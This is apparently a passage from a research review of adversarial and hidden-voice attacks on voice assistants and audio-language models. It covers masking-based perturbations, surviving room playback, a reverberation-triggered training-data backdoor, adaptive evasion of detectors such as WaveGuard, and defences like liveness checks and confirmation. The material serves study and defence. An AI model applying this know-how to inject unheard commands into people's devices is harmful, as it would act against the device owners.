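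An attack works only if the model can still interpret the altered speech. In the digital tests by Liu and colleagues, foreign-language commands succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 6% for whispered commands and 8% for commands whose spectrum was inverted so that low frequencies became high ones. Whispering and inversion remove or rearrange so much of what identifies the words that the attack mostly fails before a room has any effect.

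A model that understands speech better can be easier to attack. Without an attack, Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93% of users' requests correctly, but it was also the most vulnerable model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite carried out only 42% correctly and followed the attacker's commands just 27% of the time. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, however, understood users as well as Gemini 3 Pro did but followed the attacker in only 45% of trials, which suggests that a model can understand a second voice without obeying it.

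### A test on a commercial phone

Liu and colleagues also attacked the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial device whose assistant can operate apps. Twenty volunteers took part in sessions indoors and outdoors, and a harmless request about the weather and a travel route served as cover for the attack. The ultrasonic attacks made the assistant carry out the attacker's command in about 60% of trials. They required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, so an attacker could not reproduce them by putting a clip in an online video.

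In a separate demonstration, a hidden command made the phone share the user's location and send the link by text message. The paper describes the office as noisy in one passage and quiet in another, so the background noise level is uncertain. The phone picked up the command with its own microphone and carried it out, so this is more direct evidence about a product than a test that passes a recording to a model on a computer.

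The ultrasonic attack works because a microphone responds slightly non-linearly to very high frequencies, which turns the signal back into audible-range speech inside the device. The assistant then receives an ordinary spoken command, without a finely tuned perturbation that the room could destroy. The attack's success is therefore not evidence that adversarial audio in the narrower sense would survive the same path.

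## What people hear in listening tests

People can't hear an ultrasonic command, but adversarial audio in the narrower sense uses audible frequencies. Listening tests are needed to find out whether people notice it, because signal measurements are a poor guide. *Devil's Whisper* compared two ways of hiding the command "take a picture" in a song: optimisation and mixing in a quiet synthetic voice. The mixture had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the optimised clip (7.15 decibels against 6.45), so the voice was slightly weaker relative to the song than the optimised changes were. Yet 60% of listeners could identify the command in the mixture, and none could in the optimised clip.

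A listener who notices a noise may not suspect that anyone has tampered with the recording, and a listener who suspects tampering may still not understand any words. This matters to an attacker because someone who hears hiss from a cheap loudspeaker will probably blame the loudspeaker, while someone who hears a voice say "open the door" may switch the device off.

### How a loud sound hides a quiet one

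In psychoacoustic masking, a loud sound makes a quieter sound at a nearby frequency inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard detail that people would not hear. Suppose a piece of music contains a 70-decibel tone at 900 Hz, and a second tone at 1,000 Hz must reach 50 decibels to be heard over it. A 45-decibel perturbation at 1,000 Hz would then be inaudible. The same perturbation at 3,000 Hz, where the music has no sound to mask it, would be easy to hear.

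To use masking in an attack, Qin and colleagues divide the carrier into overlapping windows of 128 milliseconds and find the strong peaks in the spectrum of each window. They estimate how much each peak raises the hearing threshold at neighbouring frequencies, and add the threshold that applies in silence. The result is a masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency band $k$. The search then penalises only the part of the perturbation that exceeds it:

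$$\ell_\theta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big),$$

where $p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level in decibels and $K$ is the number of bands. In the example, a perturbation of 45 decibels at 1,000 Hz adds nothing to the sum, and one of 53 decibels adds 3.

This penalty allows a powerful perturbation as long as the carrier masks it. Ettenhofer and colleagues use a more detailed version that treats tones and noise-like sounds as separate kinds of masker. When perturbations were not prepared for playback, their masked ones had about 37 times the power of those made by the conventional method, but listeners rated 36% of the masked clips as clean, compared with 14% of the conventional ones.

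### Why playback weakens masking

The attacker computes the masking threshold for the original file, but people hear the file after a loudspeaker and a room have changed it. Qin and colleagues argue that the threshold remains a good guide because a room affects the carrier and the perturbation in the same way at each frequency. However, sound at one frequency can also mask sound at nearby frequencies, and a room can change the levels of neighbouring frequencies by very different amounts.

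Suppose a reflection at half amplitude travels 1.7 metres farther than the direct sound and reaches the listener 5 milliseconds later. It weakens the music's tone at 900 Hz by 6 decibels and strengthens the perturbation at 1,000 Hz by 3.5 decibels. If the masking threshold falls by as much as the tone, it drops from 50 to 44 decibels. The perturbation rises from 45 to 48.5 decibels, so the listener can now hear it.

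A small loudspeaker can also make a perturbation audible by failing to reproduce the low notes meant to mask it. In attacks on live speech, hearing with two ears helps listeners separate the voice from a perturbation that comes from a different place.

People also tend to be away from the microphone. A person on a sofa hears the clip through a different room response, so masking may work beside the smart speaker but fail at the sofa, or the reverse.

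Playback can also make a perturbation harder to notice. Reverberation from a loud note may cover it in the pause that follows, background noise may cover it elsewhere, and people expect small loudspeakers to sound imperfect. A listening test that uses the audio files directly therefore cannot show whether a clip would be more or less noticeable in a room.

In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr and colleagues partly accounted for this by applying a measured room response to both the original and the altered clip before calculating the signal-to-noise ratio, because this is closer to what a person in the room would hear. They describe what remains audible as unstructured noise that reveals nothing about the hidden words, but report no listening test to support this.

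### What listeners reported

Four studies tested their clips on people. In all four, listeners heard the audio files on headphones or their own equipment, not the sound an attack would produce in a room. The table covers clips that the researchers had played in real or simulated rooms, or had prepared for playback.

| Study | Listeners | Noticed something abnormal | Made out the hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
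| Yakura and Sakuma | 25 per clip, online | 32% to 56%, depending on the clip | Nobody |
| Qin and colleagues, masked clips | Online, with headphones | 83% (unaltered speech: 6%) | Not asked |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, masked clips | 25 colleagues and friends, online | 94% (unaltered speech: 18%) | Nobody |
| *Devil's Whisper* | Online, apparently 70 answers per assistant | 82.5% | Nobody at first, 1.4% on a second hearing |

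Yakura and Sakuma played each clip three times and asked a different question each time. They first asked whether the listener had heard anything abnormal. They then revealed that the clip contained a voice and asked for any words the listener could make out, and nobody gave the target phrase. Finally, they offered eight phrases to choose from, and most people still said they could not tell. Across all six clips, listeners chose a phrase 46 times and were right six times, about the one in eight expected from guessing.

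The comments suggest that many listeners who noticed something were not suspicious. They compared the sound to a bad phone connection, heavy compression or birds in the background. But Yakura and Sakuma report no answers for the unaltered music, so it is unclear how many people would have called that abnormal too. The figures that Yakura and Sakuma cite from the earlier *CommanderSong* study show a similar pattern, with about 65% of listeners noticing abnormal noise but only 2.2% realising that the lyrics had changed.

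In the *Devil's Whisper* survey, people said whether each clip sounded like normal music, music with noise or music with someone talking. For the optimised clips, 17.5% chose normal music, 66.4% noise and 16.1% talking, and nobody recognised more than half of the command's words on first hearing. For plain mixtures of music and speech that worked about as often on the assistants, 93.9% heard talking, and 42.9% recognised more than half of the words on first hearing.

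The researchers had also chosen their carriers partly by ear, starting with ten songs and dropping five because the hidden commands were more noticeable in them. An attacker can make the same choice, but the results do not apply to every song a victim happens to play. On the demonstration page, Chen, Yuan and colleagues suggest playing the clips to people who do not know the commands. That is a fair test for listeners who hear a clip by chance, but not for those who already suspect a particular command.

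Answers also depend on what else people hear in the test. Fewer listeners reported noise in unaltered recordings in Qin and colleagues' second test than in their first. Qin and colleagues think this is because the second test included the much noisier clips made for simulated rooms, which may have made clean speech sound cleaner by contrast.

Listeners in these tests could replay each clip and heard 20 comparisons in a row. They became about 3% better at spotting altered clips in the second half. People at home usually pay less attention and hear a clip once, so the tests may overstate how often people would notice the same sound in daily life.

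### What surviving a room costs

Two studies asked people whether an altered clip and the original were identical. This is the most direct measure of how much more audible alterations become when they are prepared for playback. The table shows how often people said the clips were identical. The percentages for Qin and colleagues' room-prepared clips are calculated from the share of listeners who heard a difference.

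| Compared with the original recording | Qin and colleagues | Ettenhofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same recording again | 85% | 90% |
| Conventional attack | 24% | 0% |
| Masked only | 76% | 44% |
| Prepared for rooms only | 5% | Not asked |
| Masked and prepared for rooms | 29% | 0% |

In both studies, preparing a masked clip for playback in rooms removed most or all of the benefit of masking. Masking still improved the room-prepared clips. Qin and colleagues' listeners found less distortion in the masked version 91% of the time, and Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners ranked the masked version's quality about the same as the conventional attack's.

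Ettenhofer and colleagues' survey showed a small picture of each sound wave beside the recording. This may have helped some people spot differences, which could partly explain why fewer of them judged the masked clips identical. Even so, all the participants who transcribed a clip wrote down the original speech correctly. Only three heard extra words, and one of them correctly identified "please" in a clip made by the conventional method.

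Masking can also make an attack less reliable. Schönherr and colleagues tested this in their laboratory at the shortest reverberation time. For clips prepared with the shortest simulated room responses, masking raised the word error rate from 42% to 70%, and none of these clips still produced the full target sentence. For clips prepared with the longest responses, the rate rose from 33% to 70%, although two of 20 clips produced the full sentence with or without masking.

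Protopopov instead got better playback results with masking, possibly because the search ran longer. He had planned to raise the weight of the masking penalty to 1, but the required number of steps grew so quickly that he settled for testing clips made at 0.15. He reports that these clips still sounded noisy, but he did not run a formal listening test.

### Reverberation as a disguise

Some researchers make the change sound like an echo instead of hiding it under the carrier. AdvReverb (2024), as *ClearMask* (2025) describes it, creates adversarial audio by adding reverberation. In general, an attack of this kind convolves the carrier $x$ with an artificial room response $r$, so that the perturbation is

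$$\delta = r*x-x .$$

If $r$ starts with the direct sound, the perturbation consists of delayed and weakened copies of the carrier. These copies have the carrier's pitch and rhythm, so listeners may take them for the acoustics of the room where the recording was made. *ClearMask*, a paper on protecting voices against deepfakes, cites research by Haas showing that people cannot distinguish reverberation that fades quickly.

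As with AudioHijack, which hides its changes in a similar way, a natural-sounding echo isn't necessarily one that survives a real room.

*Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a real room's reverberation for a different kind of attack, a backdoor. To tamper with a model's training data, the attacker estimates the target room's reverberation from its size, its wall materials and the positions of the speaker and the device. The attacker then applies similar reverberation to selected training recordings and gives them a false label. The model works normally until someone says a chosen command, or a chosen person speaks, in that room. The room's reverberation then triggers the false output, so the attacker needs no loudspeaker.

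The attack worked in more than 92% of trials on models that recognise spoken commands and more than 97% on models that recognise speakers. These results are weak evidence about perturbations used against an untampered model. Such a perturbation has to exploit weaknesses the model already has, and the room's reverberation can destroy it. With the backdoor, the attacker has trained the model to respond to that reverberation, so it triggers the attack. The attack therefore depends on the particular room, and its success rate fell sharply in dissimilar rooms and after a complete rearrangement of the furniture.

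Chen, Xu and colleagues tested whether 30 volunteers could pick out altered recordings. The volunteers first heard examples, then judged 20 clips in random order. They flagged 21.67% of the clips with added reverberation and 50% to 87% of the clips with other backdoor triggers, such as tones, background noise or adversarial perturbations.

The 21.67% is hard to interpret because the published rates do not include false alarms on unaltered clips. It is close to the 19% of unaltered recordings in which Qin and colleagues' first group heard noise. The volunteers also flagged about half of the clips carrying a 21,000 Hz tone, which is above the normal range of human hearing. The tone added a quarter of a second to the end of each clip, so they may have noticed the extra length or a click rather than the tone itself.

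This test is mainly relevant to whether someone checking the training data would notice the tampering. During the attack, people nearby hear a person speaking normally and can understand the words.

### Robust and unnoticed in the same test

Among studies that perturb audio to attack an untampered model, Yakura and Sakuma come closest to showing that clips can work in playback and go unnoticed. Nobody made out the hidden phrase in the six clips that had never failed in playback. But many listeners noticed something abnormal, and the listening test used the files themselves, not the sound in the meeting room. *Devil's Whisper* has stronger evidence that its clips work, because they controlled commercial assistants, but more than four in five answers reported noise or talking. Ettenhofer and colleagues also ran both playback and listening tests, but their masked, room-prepared clips never produced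 the exact target in the office, and listeners rated only 6% of them as clean.

There is therefore much better evidence that an attacker can hide the meaning of a command than that the sound goes unnoticed. To test both together, researchers would have to play clips in a furnished room while people sit at ordinary distances from the device, and record whether the device obeys. They would then have to ask the people what they heard, before telling them about the attack. They would also have to play the unaltered carriers through the same loudspeaker, because some listeners will report noise in those too.

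## Tests of defences against played-back attacks

People in a room may not notice an attack, so researchers have looked for ways to block attacks automatically. Some defences slightly distort the incoming sound, on the assumption that this destroys the adversarial perturbation but leaves speech intact. Others detect signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker, check who is speaking, or restrict what spoken commands can do. Most published tests used sound files rather than audio played in a room, so they give little direct evidence about how well these defences work against played-back attacks.

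### Comparing transcripts before and after a distortion

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector on the fragility of digital attacks. It transcribes the incoming sound $x$, applies a distortion $g$, transcribes the result, and flags the sound if the character error rate (CER) between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$\text{CER}\big(C(x),\,C(g(x))\big) > t .$$

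The researchers tried five distortions. Resampling removes everything above 3 kHz, quantising rounds each sample to one of 64 levels, and filtering weakens the lowest and highest frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description. Mel inversion uses only the energy in 80 frequency bands, and linear predictive coding (LPC) uses a simple model of the vocal tract.

The tests measured detection by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered clip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 100 normal recordings and 100 clips made by Carlini and Wagner's method, every distortion scored at least 0.99. In one example, quantising the audio changed the transcript from "browse to evil dot com" back to almost exactly what the speaker had said.

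### Why surviving a room could defeat the detector

An attacker who prepares a clip for playback optimises it to withstand reverberation, and often noise and band limits too. The detector distorts audio in similar ways. Filtering is a convolution, like the effect of a loudspeaker, rounding errors act much like noise, and resampling limits the bandwidth. If the clip still works after the distortion, the transcripts from before and after both contain the attacker's sentence, and the detector finds no difference.

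Hussain and colleagues tested this by including Qin and colleagues' attack, which is optimised over simulated rooms. The detection AUC fell to 0.93 with quantising but stayed at 1.00 with the other four distortions. As expected, the perturbations withstood distortion better than those of Qin and colleagues' masked attack. In one case, quantising changed the transcript from "hey google cancel my medical appointment" to "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment", a difference of only about 14% of the characters. For most clips, however, the difference was large enough to detect.

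The test is weaker than these figures suggest. Qin and colleagues' search simulated reverberation but not the noise and band limits that Yakura and Sakuma needed for their clips to work through a loudspeaker. Only 47% of the attacks succeeded, and the detection results do not separate them from the failures, which may have been easier to detect. The researchers also tested the detector on audio files, not on recordings made in a room.

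A real room distorts sound before it reaches the detector. This could help the defender, because a perturbation that barely works after the first distortion may fail after a second. It could also cause false alarms. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, the recogniser transcribed only 31% of unaltered sentences perfectly, and further distortion would probably change many of those transcripts again. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to record working attacks and ordinary speech in the same rooms and run the detector on both.

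### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows the distortion can include it in the search:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\ell\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\,y\big).$$

This attack works like averaging over rooms, but with the untouched file and the distorted file in place of two rooms. Hussain and colleagues ran it on DeepSpeech with progressively higher limits on the size of the perturbation. Without a defence, the attack needed a perturbation whose peak was 45.3 decibels below the recording's.

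| Distortion | Peak of the perturbation relative to the recording | Exact target after distortion | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantising | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Resampling | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion, loosest cap | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
| LPC, loosest cap | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |

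An AUC far below 0.5 means the altered clips looked more stable than normal speech. The attacker defeated the first three distortions with fairly quiet perturbations. Mel inversion and LPC failed only once the perturbation was clearly audible, probably because they discard the waveform's fine detail and keep mainly the broad features that carry speech.

This protection works best against an attacker who needs to keep the added noise quiet, and many attackers who use loudspeakers already accept louder noise. It is unknown whether clips as noisy as some of Yakura and Sakuma's would get past Mel inversion or LPC, because their search did not include either distortion.

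### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, accepted that attacks would exist and tried to make them audible. They removed sound below the masking threshold and frequencies outside 200 to 7,000 Hz, then retrained Kaldi on what was left. The recogniser no longer responded to sounds that people cannot hear, so an attacker had to use audible ones.

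The researchers tested the filter against an attacker with full knowledge of the system, who tried to hide "send secret financial report" in 50 speech recordings. With the masking threshold at its normal level, all 50 attempts succeeded. When they raised the threshold by 12 decibels, so that the filter also removed some audible sound, two attempts succeeded, and their perturbations were on average about 16 decibels stronger than the speech. Raising it by 14 decibels stopped all 50, but the word error rate on normal speech was then 7.8%, compared with 5.9% for unmodified Kaldi.

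The paper's main result is that the defence forces attackers to add 24 decibels more noise. This average is very uncertain because it compares just the two successful clips with masked attacks on the unmodified recogniser. A listening test with 355 people supports the broader claim that attacks on the modified recogniser are easy to hear.

Eisenhofer and colleagues fed all the clips in directly. They expect an attacker using a loudspeaker to need even more distortion, in which case a milder filter might be enough. Against playback, the drop from 50 successes to two matters more than forcing the attack to be audible, because clips that survive a room are usually noisy already. The filter could also cause more errors for normal users in a room than the researchers measured on read speech, because it may remove faint consonants from a distant person's voice.

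### Detectors for audio-language models

In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested four of *WaveGuard*'s distortions against AudioHijack, again using audio files. All four gave an AUC below 0.6, little better than guessing, even though AudioHijack's search included none of them. The researchers suggest that the distortions fail to remove a perturbation shaped like reverberation.

The detector may also have failed because of how Chen and colleagues adapted it. Comparing transcripts no longer works, because an audio-language model can word its answer in many ways, so they compared the probabilities the model assigned to its output before and after the distortion. They acknowledge that this signal is unstable. They also left out Mel inversion, which Hussain and colleagues recommend for products because it caught the most attacks at very low false-alarm rates. The result shows that this version of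 the detector fails on these models, but not that the perturbations would still work when played in a room.

Hiding part of the encoded audio from the model worked somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. But at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the detector still missed 21% to 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of normal clips.

The most successful detector examined how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request. It found 93% of the attacks, and 98% of the clips it flagged were attacks. When Chen and colleagues weakened the part of the attack that draws attention to the clip, the detector found only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. Attention reflects how much a clip influences the model, so this detector may depend less on acoustic detail than one that compares distorted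 copies, but nobody has tested it on recordings of clips played through loudspeakers.

### Traces of a loudspeaker

Every over-the-air attack needs a loudspeaker, however robust the perturbation is, so liveness detectors try to distinguish a loudspeaker from a person speaking. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) does this by analysing how the sound's power is spread across frequencies.

The reported equal error rate for replayed voices was 0.3% on one dataset and 11.6% on another, which was public. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks the detector misses equals the share of genuine speech it rejects. At 11.6%, the system would reject about one in nine genuine commands. The large difference suggests that results depend heavily on the recordings and equipment.

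Void also detected 99.7% of hidden voice commands (the garbled sounds used in early attacks on phones) and 98.2% of attacks that combined replayed speech with a live voice. Its lowest detection rate was 86.3%, when the attacker adjusted the frequency balance of the replayed sound. Of these tests, this one comes closest to simulating an attacker who knows about the defence, but it is less demanding than a search for adversarial audio that includes the detector in its loss function.

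Rooms also make the defender's task harder, because the detector has to separate the loudspeaker's effect on the frequency balance from the room's effect, which grows with distance from the microphone. A detector trained on people speaking close to a phone may therefore reject someone speaking from a sofa, or miss a loudspeaker that it would detect at half a metre.

A liveness detector also blocks legitimate uses of loudspeakers. Someone who speaks through a speech synthesiser, for example, would need an exception, which an attacker could try to exploit.

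### Whose voice is speaking

Speaker recognition, which lets an assistant obey only its owner, should block a command that someone else has hidden in a song. But attackers can target speaker recognition too, and published attacks on commercial smart speakers succeeded about half the time. The room also alters the frequency balance of speech heard from a distance, which can make the owner's voice sound different to the system. A strict matching threshold may then reject the owner from across the room, and loosening it makes impersonation easier.

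Liu and colleagues' CADV defence doesn't need a stored voice profile. It separates the incoming sound into two tracks and compares the voices. It blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough, seems to be in a different voice from the first and contains meaningful words.

In digitally mixed tests, CADV reduced the success rate of all ten kinds of attack, from an average of 49% to 14%. The rate for attacks with high-frequency commands fell from 71% to 2%, but attacks with foreign-language commands still worked 29% of the time and ultrasonic ones 34%.

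CADV's false alarm rate depended on the background noise. For each setting, Liu and colleagues added recorded noise to 200 harmless requests. CADV wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of them in a station, a street, a bus or a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room with several people talking. Without a way to recognise the user's voice, it can mistake a colleague's conversation for an injected command. Reverberation could cause more false alarms if echoes of the user's own voice end up in the second track.

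Liu and colleagues warn that a replayed or cloned copy of the user's voice could also get past the comparison. An optimised perturbation may go undetected because a separate speech recogniser has to find words in the second track, and a perturbation computed for one model may contain no words that another can transcribe. CADV also has nothing to compare if the attack plays while nobody is speaking. Its results therefore apply mainly to spoken commands that overlap the user's request, which is the attack it was designed to stop.

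### Checking the action instead of the sound

All acoustic checks become less certain in a room, but the room doesn't affect a rule that someone must press a button before the front door opens. Wang and colleagues point out that perceiving an instruction correctly does not establish its source or the speaker's authority to give it. Accurate transcription alone therefore doesn't give an assistant reason to carry out a command.

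The simplest restriction is to keep sensitive actions out of voice control. *Alexa Protect me from cyber fraud*, advice from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends limiting assistants to commands that involve no online purchases or authorisations. This works against any attack on those actions, but it makes the assistant less convenient.

Asking the user for confirmation preserves more of that convenience. AudioHijack was already less successful against Voxtral-Mini because the model tended to request confirmation before sending an email. However, an attacker who controls the model's text may be able to suppress that request, so it is safer for the software that carries out tool calls to require confirmation.

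Confirming a command with a button on the user's phone is safer than confirming it aloud, because a played sound can't press the button. If the assistant asks aloud and accepts a spoken "yes", the attacker can add that word to the clip after a suitable pause, and one short word is an easier target than a full command. The question would alert anyone in the room, but it gives no protection in an empty house.

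Frequent confirmation questions make an assistant tiresome, and people may start to approve requests without thinking. Suppose someone makes 20 requests a day in a busy meeting room, two of which are sensitive. If the assistant asked for confirmation after every CADV alarm, a false-alarm rate of 35% would produce about seven unnecessary questions a day. If it asked only about sensitive requests, there would be two questions a day, and the protection would not depend on detecting the attack.

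Confirmation does not help when the answer is what causes harm. AudioHijack can make a model repeat false information or refuse a request without using a tool. Chen and colleagues had the model check its own answers against the user's request, which caught 28% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 4%. The check caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse to help or claim it could not hear the audio, because such answers look like ordinary failures.

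## Reported incidents and what an attacker needs

Television programmes and advertisements have set off voice assistants in people's homes, and researchers have made a smart speaker obey commands played through its own loudspeaker. In each case, anyone in the room could have understood the words that triggered the device. These cases show that broadcast or streamed sound can make an assistant act, but not that perturbations work outside the laboratory.

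### Voices on television

According to BBC News' *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, a 2014 advertisement in which the actor Aaron Paul said "Xbox On" woke many games consoles fitted with a voice sensor. In a better-known case, from January 2017, the San Diego station CW6 reported that a six-year-old in Texas had ordered a dollhouse and cookies by talking to her family's Amazon Echo. A presenter repeated the girl's request on air, and viewers complained that their Echos had reacted. The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) reported that these devices had also tried to order dollhouses. iTech Post's *Alexa Went On A Dollhouse Shopping Spree* (2017) claimed that the remark would cost some viewers $160.

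The fact-checking website Snopes could not find any viewer who had received an unwanted dollhouse. Its staff tried several versions of the request on two devices, and Alexa never placed an order without asking for confirmation. Amazon told Snopes that a customer has to ask for a product and then answer "yes". Snopes ran these tests about a month after the broadcast, so Amazon could have changed the software in between. The broadcast probably woke some Echos, but there is no good evidence that it caused a purchase.

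In April 2017, Burger King ran a television advertisement that triggered voice assistants on purpose. An actor said, "Okay, Google: What is the Whopper burger?" so that Google Home speakers would read out the start of Wikipedia's article on the burger. Phones and smart speakers around the United States responded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*. People soon began editing the article, which gave them a chance to choose what the devices read aloud. One version listed cyanide among the ingredients.

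Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017) reported that about three hours after the advertisement launched, Google Home speakers still lit up when it played but no longer answered. They still answered when a person asked the same question. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) concluded that Google had apparently registered the sound clip to block it, as it did with its own advertisements. Burger King aired altered versions that night and claimed they "100% triggered" the speakers, but it published no count of devices.

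Google could probably block adversarial audio the same way, without knowing how the perturbation works. But someone would first have to notice the attack and identify the recording, which is harder when nobody can hear the command. The altered advertisements also suggest that an attacker could get past such a block by changing the clip.

### A smart speaker that obeyed itself

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, made an Amazon Echo Dot carry out commands from its own loudspeaker, so an attacker didn't have to place one in the room. An attacker who had been near the device for about 25 seconds could stream commands to it over Bluetooth. A distant attacker could instead trick the owner into opening an Alexa app that played a malicious radio station.

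Most of the tests used ordinary synthetic speech. The Echo lowers its playback volume after it detects the wake word, so the rest of the command reached its microphones more faintly. Longer commands often failed, and every attempt to dial a phone number failed until the researchers found a second flaw that kept the volume up. Using that flaw, they turned off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, placed calls in 11 of 15 and bought items in all five attempts. The recording also included the "yes" needed when Alexa asked for confirmation.

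The commands generally worked best when the Echo stood among other objects. The researchers attribute this to reflections from nearby surfaces, which carry the sound back to the microphones. Reflections therefore helped plain speech here, although they usually damage adversarial perturbations.

The researchers also generated adversarial clips with the published *Devil's Whisper* software. When another loudspeaker played these clips close to the Echo, 3% of them woke it at the default perturbation strength setting. Raising that setting by 10% increased the share to 83.5%. Clips played through the Echo's own loudspeaker needed much stronger perturbations. Even then, at most 16% of the clips made from any one song woke the device, and at most 2% made it carry out the whole command. The most effective clips worked again in only about 15% of repeat plays. At still higher settings, clipping and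 distortion reduced the success rate. Echo cancellation and the drop in volume after the wake word may each explain part of this poor result, but the tests did not separate their effects.

Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the attack's severity at 9.8 out of 10. Amazon later told Threatpost that it had fixed the flaw that allowed remote attacks through Alexa apps.

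A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because the owner of a targeted home might never find out. An owner who comes back to find the lights off can check the assistant's log, but it lists the words the recogniser transcribed, whether they came from a person or a song. Amazon also stored recordings of commands by default at the time of these tests, so an investigator could in principle listen to the sound itself, but few owners would think to ask for that after a minor malfunction.

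### What playback adds and removes

An attacker who plays a sound aloud does not need access to the file or data stream that the model receives. A digital attack requires an account with the service, or a way to get an altered file to someone who will upload it. A loudspeaker can reach someone else's device, even one that accepts no files. Playing sound aloud also creates several new problems for the attacker, who can avoid most of them by using plain speech.

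| Requirement | Digital attack | Adversarial audio through a loudspeaker | Plain speech through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The input file or stream | A loudspeaker within range | A loudspeaker within range |
| Knowledge of the model | Its parameters, many queries or similar models | The same | None |
| Knowledge of the room | None | A varied set of likely rooms, or a very short distance | None |
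| Timing | Rarely matters | The device must be listening | The device must be listening |
| Volume | No playback volume to set | Above the noise, without much distortion | Above the noise |
| People nearby | Hear nothing if nobody plays the file | May hear noise, and the device's reply | Hear the command and the reply |
| Action | Whatever the service does with its output | Whatever the device allows by voice | Whatever the device allows by voice |

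An attacker can use someone else's loudspeaker, such as a television, a radio or a phone playing a video, but then the attacker does not decide where it stands or how loud it is. An attacker who places a loudspeaker in the room can choose both, but risks someone finding it.

A clip without the wake word has to play after the user has woken the device, so it may overlap the user's request. Liu and colleagues tested this overlap in 22,000 runs of audio-language models on digitally mixed sound. Attacks with altered speech worked about as well or better when they covered more of the user's words, so they did not need exact timing. But when they covered more than three-quarters of the request, the models often carried out the user's own request less than 20% of the time, which would give the user a reason to check what the device is doing.

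The attacker also gets less feedback than in a digital attack, where they can usually read the system's output and try again. Someone who hides a command in a video will not normally learn whether any device carried it out.

The harm a successful attack does depends mainly on what the device can do without further checks. A smart speaker that only plays music is a poor target. Wang and colleagues point out that assistants built on audio-language models may also store what they hear and use it in later conversations. One successful play could then affect the assistant's behaviour after the sound has stopped.

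### Playing a clip more than once

An unreliable clip can still be useful to an attacker who is able to repeat it. If each play succeeds with probability $p$ and the plays are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ plays is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each play independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 22 plays works is $1-0.9^{22}\approx 0.90$. At ten seconds per play, 22 plays take less than four minutes.

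Plays in one room are not independent, however. The loudspeaker, the microphone and the walls stay where they are, so every play passes through nearly the same room response. Background noise, people's movements and the clip's alignment with the recogniser's windows do vary, but they may not be enough to rescue a clip that does not suit the room. If $p_r$ is the success rate in room $r$, the chance of at least one success in a randomly chosen room is

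$$P = 1-\mathbb{E}_r\big[(1-p_r)^n\big],$$

which can never exceed the result for independent plays with the same average rate. The table compares three cases in which the average is always 10% per play.

| Success rate per play | 22 plays in one room | One play in each of 22 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every room | 90% | 90% |
| 50% in a fifth of rooms, never in the rest | 20% | 90% |
| 100% in a tenth of rooms, never in the rest | 10% | 90% |

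Real attacks can resemble the lower rows. AudioJailbreak's results against Qwen-Audio at 3 metres did, although the successes were concentrated in certain requests rather than certain rooms.

Repetition can even lower the success rate. Esposito and colleagues found that the Echo stopped recognising commands in certain synthetic voices after too many plays in a short time. They suspect this is a defence against replayed recordings. The commands worked again after a few minutes without use, after someone moved the device, or with a slight change of pitch. Changing the pitch would probably ruin a finely tuned perturbation, so an attacker using adversarial audio would do better to prepare several different clips. A second clip may also work in a room where the first always fails. But each extra play gives people nearby another chance to notice the attack.

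### One broadcast in many rooms

A broadcast plays the clip once in each of many rooms instead of repeatedly in one room. The right-hand column of the table stays at 90% however much the rooms differ, because each new room is an independent draw. Even if a clip works in only one room in 1,000, an attacker who reaches 10,000 rooms with a suitable assistant can expect about ten successes, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. A laboratory test of 100 plays would most likely record no successes for the same clip.

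This calculation assumes that the rooms fail independently, but many of the devices run the same software. An update that stops the recogniser from responding to the clip, or a block like the one Google apparently used against Burger King, would make the attack fail on all of them at once. The average success rate is also likely to be lower than in a laboratory, because viewers choose the volume, put their smart speakers several metres from the television and talk during the programme.

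An attacker who broadcasts a command cannot choose the victims. Every device hears the same command, so it has to make sense in a stranger's home. "Turn off the light" may work in many homes, but a command that uses the name an owner gave a particular door lock will not. Broadcasting therefore suits someone who wants to cause a nuisance, or to make many devices call one number or open one app, better than someone with a particular target.

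### Why not simply play a plain command?

An attacker who controls a loudspeaker near an assistant could wait until everyone has gone out and play an ordinary recording of the command. This requires no model, search or simulated rooms, and recognisers are built to cope with how rooms change speech. Esposito and colleagues gave up on adversarial clips because so few worked through the Echo's own loudspeaker, and suggested that an attacker would instead send plain commands at night.

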